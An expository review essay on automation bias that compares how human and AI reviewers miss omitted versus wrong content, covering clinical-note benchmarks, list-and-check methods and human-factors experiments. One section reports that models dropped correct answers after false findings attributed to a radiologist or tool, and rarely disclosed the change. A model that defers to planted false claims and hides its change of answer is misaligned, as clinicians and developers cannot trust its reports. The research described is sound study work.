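Many people who now use generated code can't read it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) studied business users who had a model analyze data for them and judged its work from plain-language explanations. The researchers controlled the quality of the explanations and asked whether such users can detect flaws at all. Researchers need to answer that question before they measure automation bias, because a manager who couldn't find the flaw even when searching for it doesn't make a commission error by accepting the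 analysis. The explanations can also mislead users. Earlier research cited in the paper found that even incorrect explanations increase reliance on an AI's recommendations.

These research teams studied the effects of a ready-made review, a label, or the reader's skill, and none designed its study to compare missing code with wrong code. Such a comparison needs a way to tell the two apart, because missing code usually produces wrong results. For example, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, a condition that *The Specification as Quality Gate* gives as a textbook place for a bug. A function without that condition treats 1900 as a leap year, so the omission produces a false output. Classifying bugs by their repair would work here. The defect is an omission if the developer has to add a condition, and a commission if she has to change one. A reviewer reading the function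 line by line could find every line reasonable and still miss an omission.

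## Are missing items harder to plant and to detect than wrong ones?

An experimenter can plant a wrong dose in a clinical note by changing one number. Removing a fact takes more work because the same fact can appear in several places. A penicillin allergy, for example, might appear in the patient's history and again in the reason for choosing another antibiotic, so deleting it from the history would still leave it in the note. Fox and colleagues located 1,791 facts in their clinical notes and found 32.0% of them in more than one place. Of the facts that were graded critical and that a note-taker could plausibly get wrong, 51.6% appeared more than once.

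The team tried to remove every trace of a fact 126 times, and only 71 attempts passed verification by a panel of AI models. In 29 of the 55 failures, the fact survived somewhere in the note. In 28, the note no longer read naturally, and in 18, the deletion also removed another fact (some attempts failed in more than one way). Some failures were avoidable because the target combined several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical and medical history, which made it unclear which sentences to delete.

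False statements seem easier to plant than omissions, although the evidence is rougher. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the team kept 93 omission pairs and gave up on 27 after repeated attempts, a failure rate of about 23%. It kept 240 pairs with an added or altered fact and gave up on 25, or about 9%. These figures exclude 26 pairs that the team dropped for other reasons.

Experimenters who delete a sentence and assume the fact is gone will therefore sometimes be wrong. They will then fault reviewers who raise no objection for missing a defect that doesn't exist.

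### Making sure that a fact is missing

Fox and colleagues used a language model to write fact sheets, which list what each note should contain. The model read the transcript of each consultation without seeing any note and gave a supporting quotation for every fact. Three further model checks looked for unsupported facts, for trivial or missing ones, and for anything that couldn't have come from the transcript. The team tested this method on consultations that the team itself had written, which already had fact sheets by their human authors. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts in those sheets.

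The model also listed about 42 facts per consultation, compared with the authors' 24. Almost any note looks incomplete against a list that long, so the team marked the facts that a competent clinician would fault a note for omitting and checked the notes only against those.

Missing facts were the most common fault in the clinicians' reference notes, which the team had to repair. In the British collection, they made up 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies, or about 11 per note, partly because the notes were meant to be brief summaries. After repair, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check, so some of the flags that the benchmark counts as false alarms may be correct.

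Complete removal often failed, so the team also deliberately removed facts only in part and recorded what remained. A "fragment trace" leaves part of the statement, as when a note mentions an allergy but no longer names the drug. A "restatement trace" leaves a full second mention, usually under another heading. The released benchmark labels each omission pair this way, which matters because complete and partial losses are very different tests.

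Omissions also vary in importance, and models grade that importance differently unless they are given written criteria. Two models graded the same 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral, and their grades matched on 66% of them. About 59% would have matched by chance, given how often each model used each grade. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.177.

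The team then wrote a rubric based on whether the next clinician would plausibly do something different because of the error. Two models using it reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details, but this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison because the pair of models and the set of details also changed. On the original, harder comparison, the rubric gave a kappa between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement. An independent clinician who applied the rubric to 12 findings from the team's companion study gave the same grade to nine and differed by one grade on three.

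### How well AI reviewers detect each kind of defect

The benchmark's main measure is paired discrimination. An AI reviewer assesses a flawed note and its clean version separately, and its score is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the worse result, with ties counting as half. A reviewer that can't tell the two apart scores 0.5.

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI reviewer. They told it to check either that the transcript supported everything in the note, or that the note was complete as well. It answered with a verdict or a score, and they asked it either once or eight times. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The version with the best score on omissions depended heavily on what survived of the fact:

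| Planted defect | Pairs | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Content added or altered | 202 | 0.939 |
| Fact removed completely | 150 | 0.690 |
| Fact removed, fragment left | 86 | 0.607 |
| Fact removed, full restatement left elsewhere | 57 | 0.526 |

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because nearly all of the commission defects were critical but only about half of the omission defects were. Severity doesn't explain the gap, though, because the same reviewer scored just 0.683 on critical omissions. All the commission pairs also came from the earlier version of the benchmark. When the team compared them with only the newly built omissions, the gap grew slightly.

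In ordinary use, a reviewer sees one note and has no clean copy to compare it with. The version in the table flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean ones.

Results for a single note depend on the model. A reviewer based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of clean ones. It still did much better on wrong content than on missing content, scoring 0.961 on commission defects and 0.683 on omission defects.

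Fu and colleagues had already established the gap outside medicine with AbsenceBench, a 2025 benchmark. As Fox and colleagues describe it, models received an original document and an edited copy and had to identify the changes. They scored between 86.2% and 99.5% on insertions, depending on the type of document, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions, even though the original contained the missing text. Reviewing clinical notes is harder because the transcript and the note use different words and a good note leaves out much of the conversation.

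Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar gap when models reviewed answer keys. They added items to some keys and removed items from others, and the models caught the extras six to seven times as often as the omissions. In one review condition, the detection rate exceeded the rate of complaints about flawless keys by 30 percentage points for extras and 9 for omissions, and the confidence interval for omissions included zero.

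A review process with this weakness can shorten an answer key, because it removes wrong items but adds few missing ones. A student who gives a correct answer that isn't on the key will still lose the mark.

### Why an absence is hard to find

The usual explanation is that nothing on the page prompts the reviewer to check for a missing item. A reviewer can see a wrong dose and compare it with the transcript, but has to think of a missing allergy before checking for it.

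AbsenceBench provides some support for this explanation. The models tested process text through "attention", in which each part of the text draws on other parts, and a deleted sentence leaves nothing to draw on. When Fu and colleagues marked each deletion, the models recovered much of their lost accuracy. Markers can't solve the problem in practice, because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omissions.

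Chen and colleagues isolated the difficulty with a simpler task. They gave models a list of numbers and a rule, such as "divisible by 3". The largest model in the main series, Qwen2.5-72B, applied the rule correctly to every number when asked about each in turn. But when asked to write out all the numbers that fit, it scored 0.79 on F1, a measure that falls when an answer leaves out correct items or includes wrong ones.

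These models had to answer without reasoning first. On a comparable task, GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.259 to 0.008 when it could reason before answering. For sets defined by a simple rule, the weakness may therefore come mostly from making the model answer without reasoning.

### Listing the facts before checking them

If the explanation is right, asking a reviewer to look harder for omissions should help little, but giving it specific facts to look for should help it find more of them. Fox and colleagues tested both approaches.

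The reviewer from the team's own company's product came with the instruction "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without raising the false-alarm rate, which was already 12.1%. Even so, the reviewer's paired discrimination was only 0.556. Asking the reviewer eight times instead of once changed little. The team then tried an optimizer, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, but its apparent gains disappeared on new consultations.

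The successful approach was to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The team did this in two ways. In the "pipeline", one model call lists the facts without seeing the note, another grades their severity, and further calls check whether each fact is present in the note. The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is missing. The other method uses a single prompt that tells the model to list and check the facts within one call. The optimizer had written this prompt in an early search, but it performed poorly until the team gave the model room to reason.

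| AI reviewer | Planted omissions: flagged | Clean twins: flagged | Real omissions: flagged | Real notes with no finding: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight versions | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single list-and-check prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods clearly improve detection of the planted omissions, but even the better one misses almost two thirds of them. The right half of the table gives results for 261 notes by commercial AI scribes, where the false-alarm rates would be hard to tolerate in practice. The true rates are probably lower, since "no finding" doesn't mean that a note was complete. After the team tightened its threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with real omissions and 5.2% of the others. A hospital would have to set such a threshold using its own notes.

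The list provides only part of the gain. In a separate test on 131 omission pairs, a reviewer asked one open question scored 0.570. Adding a list of facts to its prompt raised the score to 0.634, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. Extra reasoning raised the plain reviewer's score only to 0.670, so more computation alone doesn't explain the pipeline's advantage.

The verdicts also have to stay separate until the final decision. When the team averaged them into a completeness score, clean notes scored 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. But a rule that reacts to every missing fact is useless. A simple recipe of this kind, which checked about 62 facts per consultation, flagged 98.7% of clean notes.

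The pipeline works in much the same way as the team built the benchmark, so it could do well on this test without being good at finding omissions. The simple recipe makes this less likely, because it used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, and its underlying scores separated flawed notes from clean ones about as well. A physician also judged ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary reviewer disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician co-wrote the paper, and the team works for Composo, which builds evaluation tools. The real notes are better evidence, because the pipeline flagged 45 that had a verified omission, and in 34 of them it appeared to name the same fact that an earlier panel had found missing.

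The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes in which a full second mention of the removed item survived, and the single prompt flagged four. Whether this is a failure is debatable, since the information is still in the note. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A clinician who checks only the allergy section would miss an allergy mentioned only in the plan.

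A list of expected facts also does little to catch invented ones, because they don't make a note less complete. The pipeline's completeness score had a paired discrimination of 0.661 on commission defects, lower than all eight ordinary versions, so it would need a second reviewer to look for false statements.

The method also needs a source for the list. Chen and colleagues found that models are poor at producing complete sets, but the transcript of a consultation supplies most of what the reviewer has to list. In the case of the reply to the patient on warfarin, however, the patient's question doesn't mention an interaction with metronidazole, so a reviewer that lists only the facts in the message will never look for the warning. It would have to get that item from the medication record and a drug reference.

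### Evidence that points the other way

Hussain and colleagues (2026) studied mental-health chatbots and, according to Fox and colleagues, found the opposite, with better scores for omissions than for false content. The scores were F1 scores, which depend on how common a defect is. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all defects and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound answers. The reviewer's F1 is 0.63 if half of the answers are defective, but 0.42 if only a tenth are. Omissions could therefore have scored higher without being easier to detect if they were more common than false statements in those conversations.

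*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds analysis tasks from company filings and other public sources. Six models attempted the finance tasks, and 85.9% of the failed answers contained unsupported facts or inferences, the most common kind of error. False content can therefore be the larger problem in naturally occurring output. This doesn't contradict the benchmark of clinical notes, because the figure describes the errors that models make, not how well a reviewer detects them.

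VADE's scoring fits the case for lists, as it suggests that missing items are fairly easy to notice once somebody has written down what should be there. Each task has a list of values or categories that a correct answer must contain, about 12 on average, and AI judges rule on each one separately. On 60 answers, the judges agreed with human reviewers on 96.7% of these rulings.

VADE's own answer keys also contained defects that nobody had planted. Finance experts reviewed 186 tasks and confirmed substantial problems in 12. Nine of these concerned fair scoring, a category that includes keys that omit a reasonable alternative answer. Two AI models that reviewed 50 finance tasks found every problem the experts had found, which suggests that models can sometimes detect omissions. But at a rate of 12 in 186, 50 tasks would contain only about three problems. The models also had instructions to look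 for missing alternatives, which is a much narrower question than whether anything is missing.

### How people compare with AI reviewers

Fox and colleagues didn't test people themselves, but they collected published figures on how often people detect omissions:

- The physicians who reviewed drafted patient messages caught about a quarter to a third.
- Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4%.
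- Twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of words missing from radiology reports, with an average of 61.8%.

The pipeline caught 24.6% of planted omissions and the single prompt caught 36.9%. These rates look similar to the physicians' and worse than those of the other two groups, but the tasks are too different to support a ranking. A missing word can leave a sentence that makes no sense, so a radiologist may notice it without knowing what the report should have said. The physicians had no source document and had to rely on their medical knowledge, whereas the AI reviewers could compare each note with its transcript.

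The human figures also come without false-alarm rates, which matter because a person who objected to every draft would catch every omission. The AI reviewer's 42% flag rate on notes with an omission looks better than the physicians' results on its own, but the reviewer also flagged 32% of clean notes.

The physicians caught false statements about as rarely as omissions, which suggests that the gap in detection between the two may be specific to AI reviewers, but the study was too small to settle this. A proper test would give human and AI reviewers the same transcripts, notes and defect-free copies of those notes.

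### When the model is the one relying on an aid

In the studies described so far, an AI reviewer looked for defects in finished work. In two experiments from 2026, the model instead had a task of its own and an aid that was sometimes wrong, as Skitka's students did.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* tested four Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. After each answer, the model received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool it could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

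Claude Opus 5 gave up a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the false finding came from the tool and in 10 of 13 when it came from the supposed radiologist. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so over 80% of the time in both conditions. The tool's finding arrived as structured data that the model had requested, while the radiologist's arrived as a plain statement in the conversation. Either difference could matter, so the results don't establish that the stronger model gives more weight to doctors than to machines. A model also didn't see the tool's false finding if it never called the tool. Claude Sonnet 5 called it in only 8 of 15 cases, and its error rate was 20% over all 15 but 37.5% over those 8.

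The models hardly ever mentioned that they had changed their answers. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as normally curved, but after receiving the radiologist's supposed finding, it reported that the diaphragm had lost its curve. The pilots who remembered signs of a fire that never happened seem to have done something similar, but the model's first description is on record. Someone reading only the final explanation would think the model had based its answer on the image.

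Although the paper defines both errors, it scores only commission errors, because the model answers first, as people did in the West Point study.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) ran a much larger experiment on computer code, with 916 pairs of functions and 11 model configurations. One function in each pair had a security flaw, and the other was the repaired version. The models judged whether each function was safe, using notes from a program that analyzes code. Some notes falsely indicated that the flawed function had the safety check it was missing. Others falsely indicated that the repaired function lacked that check.

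False assurances lowered models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, and models disputed them far more often than false assurances. The difference appeared again in a repeat with seven new models.

This result may be another case of absence being hard to verify. A model can refute a false warning by finding the check in the code, but to refute a false assurance it has to establish that the check is nowhere in the function. Models might also check good news less carefully. Testing an assurance that the code openly contradicts, such as a claim that a block of memory holds 64 bytes when it is declared to hold 32, would help separate the two explanations.

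Telling models to be skeptical didn't reliably help. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when it verified each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed. Another model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

A model that believes a false assurance and so misses a flaw makes a commission error, as does the driver whose computer displays "no problem". One could measure omission errors by comparing how often models miss a flaw when the notes cover only other parts of the function with how often they miss it when they have no notes. Liu and Gao's experiment includes both conditions, though their main measure of deference compares false notes with true ones.

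An early trial by Liu and Gao comes closer to showing an omission error. A model working without notes judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly. When it was given the program's facts as a checklist, it got only five or six right, because it declared more functions safe once it had dealt with every item. The trial was small, and Liu and Gao don't establish that the flaws were missing from the checklists. But a checklist drawn up by a faulty aid could plausibly make a reviewer stop looking too soon, even though a list drawn from the source helped with the clinical notes.

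## Does what reduces one error reduce the other?

The attentional account holds that omission and commission errors both come from checking too little. If so, a remedy that makes people check more should reduce both. If it reduces only one, the errors may have partly different causes, and a single score for "automation bias" would hide that the other error hadn't changed.

A measure may reduce one error more than the other for mundane reasons, though. A reminder attached to the aid's recommendations doesn't prompt people to check when the aid recommends nothing, so it would probably not reduce omission errors. One error may also have more room for improvement, since eliminating automation bias would only return people to their unaided performance. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, that would remove almost nine in ten commission errors but fewer than four in ten omission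 errors, because students often missed the dangerous medicine even without alerts.

### Training, reminders and a second person

The most direct test used the flight task from Skitka's first study, shortened to four flights. The 144 students flew alone or in pairs, which made 48 solo crews and 48 two-person crews. The monitor again left six events unannounced and gave six wrong directives. In the pairs, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch the gauges and map and worked through 75 multiplication problems. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive. Each crew also received one of three kinds of training:

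| What the trainer told the crew | Wrong directives followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check every directive | 3.31 |
| You must check every directive, and here are the two errors people make with such aids and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

In a study that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, training about automation bias reduced commission errors, and nothing else affected them. No factor, including training, affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

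The "Verify" prompt had no detectable effect on omission or commission errors. It appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so students couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt, and they may soon have stopped reading it.

The training about both errors is more informative, because it also told students to watch the gauges and map when the monitor was silent. Perhaps the advice was easier to apply to directives, since a directive gives students a moment to remember to check. To catch an unannounced event, they have to keep the advice in mind for the whole flight.

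Combining the two kinds of error into one score would have hidden the difference. If omission errors stayed at 1.85 in every group, the training cut the total by 22%, from 5.69 to 4.44. Anyone who saw only the total could wrongly conclude that students had become better at noticing unannounced events.

The evidence that training affects the two errors differently is weaker than it looks. Only 32 crews received each kind of training, and omission errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.81. If the training had reduced omission errors by a third, as it did commission errors, the experiment would probably not have detected the reduction. About half of the participants made no omission errors, so they had no room to improve.

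The evidence on commission errors may also be weaker than reported. Skitka gives a test statistic (F) of 12.80 for the effect of training, but the printed means and standard deviations imply about 3.8. The effect is still statistically significant at that value, but the difference between the last two groups in the table could be due to chance. Explaining the two errors to participants may therefore add little to ordering them to check every directive.

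Surprisingly, pairs did no better than people working alone. If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, and pairs would average 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85. Skitka discusses "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group, and cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes as people working alone. The multiplication problems may have distracted the co-pilots too, and a co-pilot who noticed something had to tell the pilot before the gauge returned to normal.

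### Seeing the aid fail

In the life-support task, students who had seen one wrong diagnosis early on were much less likely to accept another. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether seeing the aid miss faults protects people against omission errors, and whether it also keeps them from accepting wrong diagnoses.

They trained 24 engineering students on a version of the same simulation and later excluded one for not following the procedure. All the students heard that the aid could fail. During one group's training, the aid missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter's feedback made sure the students knew. The other group saw no failures. In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. It later missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis of the fourteenth.

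At the first missed fault, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had seen some. At the second, the rates were 22% and 18%, so the first group seems to have learned from a single miss during the test what the other group had learned in training. Each group had only about ten students, but those who had seen misses also opened more readings while no alarm was on, 19 a minute compared with 14 for the other group.

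Their extra vigilance didn't extend to the aid's diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, the two groups verified diagnoses about equally thoroughly, opening about 60% of the necessary readings on average. Nearly equal shares of each group later accepted the false diagnosis, 74% of the students overall. That result is weak evidence by itself, because both groups had already been through two missed faults. The checking figures are better evidence because they come from before the aid's first failure in the test.

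Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave students false diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but an exploratory analysis found no extra checking when the aid gave no alert. People seem to learn to watch for the kind of failure they have seen, so training with only one kind could leave them vulnerable to the other.

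The students who accepted the false diagnosis did not make more omission errors than those who rejected it, although a study with a sample of 23 could easily miss a moderate link. In Skitka's flight task, the same beliefs about the aid were associated with both types of error.

These results are compatible with the attentional account. A student could develop two separate habits, not watching the gauges and not verifying diagnoses, each of which weakens only when the corresponding failure occurs. The two errors could then have a common cause without having a common remedy.

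A fair comparison also has to make both failures equally unexpected. Wickens and colleagues point out that earlier studies of decision aids comparing wrong advice with missing advice did not separate the type of failure from how much people expected it.

### Making people accountable

Accountability may be another remedy, since people who expect to justify their decisions to someone else are less prone to several biases. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describe two experiments on accountability, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. But this compares participants who reported feeling accountable with those who didn't, and the researchers didn't assign that feeling.

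In their 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied the demands for accountability they placed on pilots, and found no significant effect on performance. Professional pilots already answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's demands may add little. Mosier and colleagues found the association between feeling accountable, double-checking and making fewer errors in analyses done afterward. A conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check her instruments, without the first causing the second.

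The evidence that assigned accountability works comes mainly from other experiments. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000; Shah and Bliss, 2017). Wilkins says they showed that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors. If so, accountability has a broader effect than training about automation bias. But Wilkins notes that in past work the researcher was present and posed as an authority figure, so participants may have been responding to being watched.

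To remove that influence, Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterward, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but they did not differ significantly in felt accountability (how prepared they felt to justify their decisions). Wilkins didn't measure omission or commission errors.

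Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, had less success with instructions. They tried to make some participants in a process-control task feel more engaged and accountable than others. When the diagnostic aid first failed, participants became significantly worse at diagnosing and managing the fault, and there were few differences between the groups.

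Accountability might also reduce commission errors more than omission errors. A doctor can imagine someone asking why she sent double the dose, but she is less likely to prepare for a question about a warning she never thought of.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Seeing a wrong suggestion first can anchor a person's judgement, so she adjusts the machine's answer instead of working out her own. If she judges the case first, she can compare her answer with the suggestion, and she has a reason to look again if they conflict.

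Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The statements in each case all pointed the same way. A fictitious AI system was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Half the participants gave their own judgement and then confirmed or modified the AI's assessment, while the rest did the reverse. A second experiment used 260 people and nine cases, with the AI wrong in three.

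| When the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct (first experiment) | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the AI's assessment (first experiment) | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Correct in all three such decisions (second experiment) | 31.3% | 29.5% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. People who judged first did much better before they saw the AI's assessment, but lost most of that advantage after seeing it. In the first experiment, 49 of these 74 people judged the third case correctly on their own, but only 32 were correct after seeing the AI's assessment, so at least 17 abandoned a correct answer.

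Only ten of the 74 ended up agreeing with the AI's answer, so at least seven of the 17 moved to "medium" instead. A researcher who counted only full agreement would report a commission error rate of 14% and miss the people whom the wrong advice had moved part of the way.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people had to identify which ingredient in a dish had the most carbohydrate. When the AI was wrong, people who answered before seeing its suggestion were more accurate and followed it less than people who saw it first. In another, by Green and Chen, people estimated the risk that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made a judgment both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment.

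The way Agudo's group asked for the final decision may explain part of the disagreement. Participants had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, which made that assessment the default again, even for those who had just given their own. Asking those participants whether they wanted to change their own answer might have preserved more of the benefit.

The AI in Agudo's experiments always gave an assessment, so the experiments don't show whether judging first protects people when an aid fails to flag something. Searching fully before seeing the aid's output should at least prevent people from cutting their search short because it flagged nothing. But a radiologist could still dismiss an area she had noted once she saw that the software hadn't marked it, much as Agudo's participants abandoned correct judgements.

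A narrower first judgement would help less. If the doctor answering the patient on warfarin looks up the metronidazole dose before opening the draft, she is more likely to catch a doubled dose, but no more likely to notice that the warning is missing. To notice that, she would have to decide beforehand what the reply should contain.

### Listing what should be there

A checklist would make that decision explicit. Before reading the draft, the doctor might write "dose, warfarin interaction, blood test" and then look for each item. If a warning were missing, an item on her list would stay unticked, giving her a cue that the draft doesn't provide.

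Listing the facts first helped AI reviewers find omissions in clinical notes, but this appears to be untested in people checking an aid's output for planted omissions. The crew study didn't test it, because its students received general advice to keep watching when the monitor was silent rather than a list of what to look for.

A doctor's own list won't help if she doesn't know about the interaction. A ready-made list could include it, but that list might also have gaps, and she might stop looking once she had ticked every item, as the model in Liu and Gao's early trial seemed to do.

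An experiment could randomly assign doctors to read the draft immediately, write their own list first, or receive a ready-made one. Some drafts would lack a necessary warning, some would contain a wrong dose, and some would have no defect. Some ready-made lists should also omit the warning missing from the draft, to test whether doctors look beyond the list. A fourth group should spend the same extra time rereading the draft, because any benefit of listing might come from the added time alone. Lists that name the topics but don't give the correct dose should reduce omission errors much more than commission errors if they work by exposing gaps.

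## What makes these studies hard to run with current models?

A trial of checklists would need hundreds of drafts with known defects, and a good model produces few of them. If a model makes a serious error in 2% of its drafts, a researcher who collects 200 drafts can expect four errors. Even if the model leaves things out as often as it gets them wrong, there is a one in eight chance that all four errors will be of the same type, and the researcher would then be unable to compare the two types.

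Current models can make too few errors for a study to reach its planned sample. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested whether a confidence score could identify wrong answers from a system that answers questions about databases. They decided in advance that they needed at least 100 wrong answers, but in their main test only 73 of GPT-5.1's 983 gradable answers were wrong.

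Experimenters therefore plant more defects than people would meet at work. Biro and colleagues planted defects in 22% of their drafted replies, eleven times the rate in the example above. The higher rate makes a study affordable, but it also changes how people check.

### How rarity changes checking

In visual search, people look for a target among other items, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) cites experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in that paper and found that rarity made people much less willing to report a target, by 1.80 standard deviations on average, but had no significant effect on how well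 they could tell targets from other items.

A reviewer can miss more defects without getting worse at detecting them. For example, she might give each draft a suspicion score that averages 0 for sound drafts and 2 for defective ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If she reports every draft that scores above 1, she misses 16% of the defects and raises a false alarm on 16% of the sound drafts. If she has learned that defects are rare and raises her threshold to 1.5, she misses 31% and raises a false alarm on 7%. A study with frequent defects could therefore underestimate misses and overestimate false alarms in settings where defects are rare.

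Expertise doesn't seem to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners. Adding reviewers may not remove it either. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets at 10% prevalence, so combining more people's judgements didn't reduce the misses.

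The strength of the effect in an office is uncertain because it depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which office workers seldom do. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people begin to count more things as targets. The smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias.

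Feedback also affects how much people rely on an aid. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Telling participants about each defect they missed may make them both readier to expect a sound draft and less trusting of a bad aid.

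Planting defects frequently can itself change how participants check. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one research group tried several remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only a burst of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, though it also raised false alarms. A study that plants a defect in every fifth draft resembles that remedy, so its participants may catch more defects than they would in their normal work.

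Visual search experiments use visible targets, so their results may not carry over to omission defects. Caruso and colleagues describe a theory with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target and one for how long she searches before giving up. Either threshold can lead a reviewer to miss a false statement. The second probably matters more for a missing statement, because the reviewer has to keep thinking of things that ought to be there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, point to lapses of attention as another cause of misses. Such lapses could badly impair the search for missing statements. If rarity affects the two types of defect differently, a study with frequent defects could be wrong about which type reviewers miss more often, as well as how often they miss each.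 Planting defects at two different rates would test this.

### How many defects a study needs

Suppose that reviewers catch 30% of omission defects and 40% of commission defects. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, with different people reviewing each type, a study needs this many error opportunities for each type of defect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353

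The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Biro and colleagues had 80 opportunities for both types together.

The formula assumes that opportunities are independent, but some reviewers are more careful than others, so each reviewer's results tend to be correlated. If each reviewer sees four defects and her results correlate at 0.2, the required number of opportunities rises from 353 by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 565, or about 141 reviewers for each type of defect. If a researcher relied on natural errors at a rate of 2%, half of them omissions, she would need more than 35,000 drafts to get even 353 omissions.

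If the same people reviewed both types, these numbers would be smaller, because differences between reviewers would largely cancel out. But finding one defect might change how a reviewer looks for the next, as may have happened with the paired failures in the prescribing experiment.

These numbers also cover only detection rates. To compare excess errors, a study needs a no-aid control for each error type, which makes four groups instead of two. Subtracting the control's error rate adds its uncertainty to the result, so each group may need roughly twice as many opportunities for error.

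Reviewing can also be slow. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which experienced programmers took a median of about 50 minutes to review one answer containing code. At that pace, reviewing 565 opportunities for one type of defect would take about 470 hours, not counting the clean twins.

### Whether planted defects resemble natural ones

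Software testers have used planted defects to estimate how many real ones a program contains. The method, called error seeding, assumes that testers find the same share of both. If they find s of the S planted defects and n of the N native ones, then n/N = s/S, and the estimated native total is:

N = nS ÷ s

If a tester plants 20 defects, her colleagues might find 16 of them, or 80%, along with 12 native ones. Assuming native defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the estimate is 12 × 20 ÷ 16 = 15 native defects, so three remain. But if native defects are only half as easy to find, her colleagues have found 40% of them, so the true total is 30 and 18 remain.

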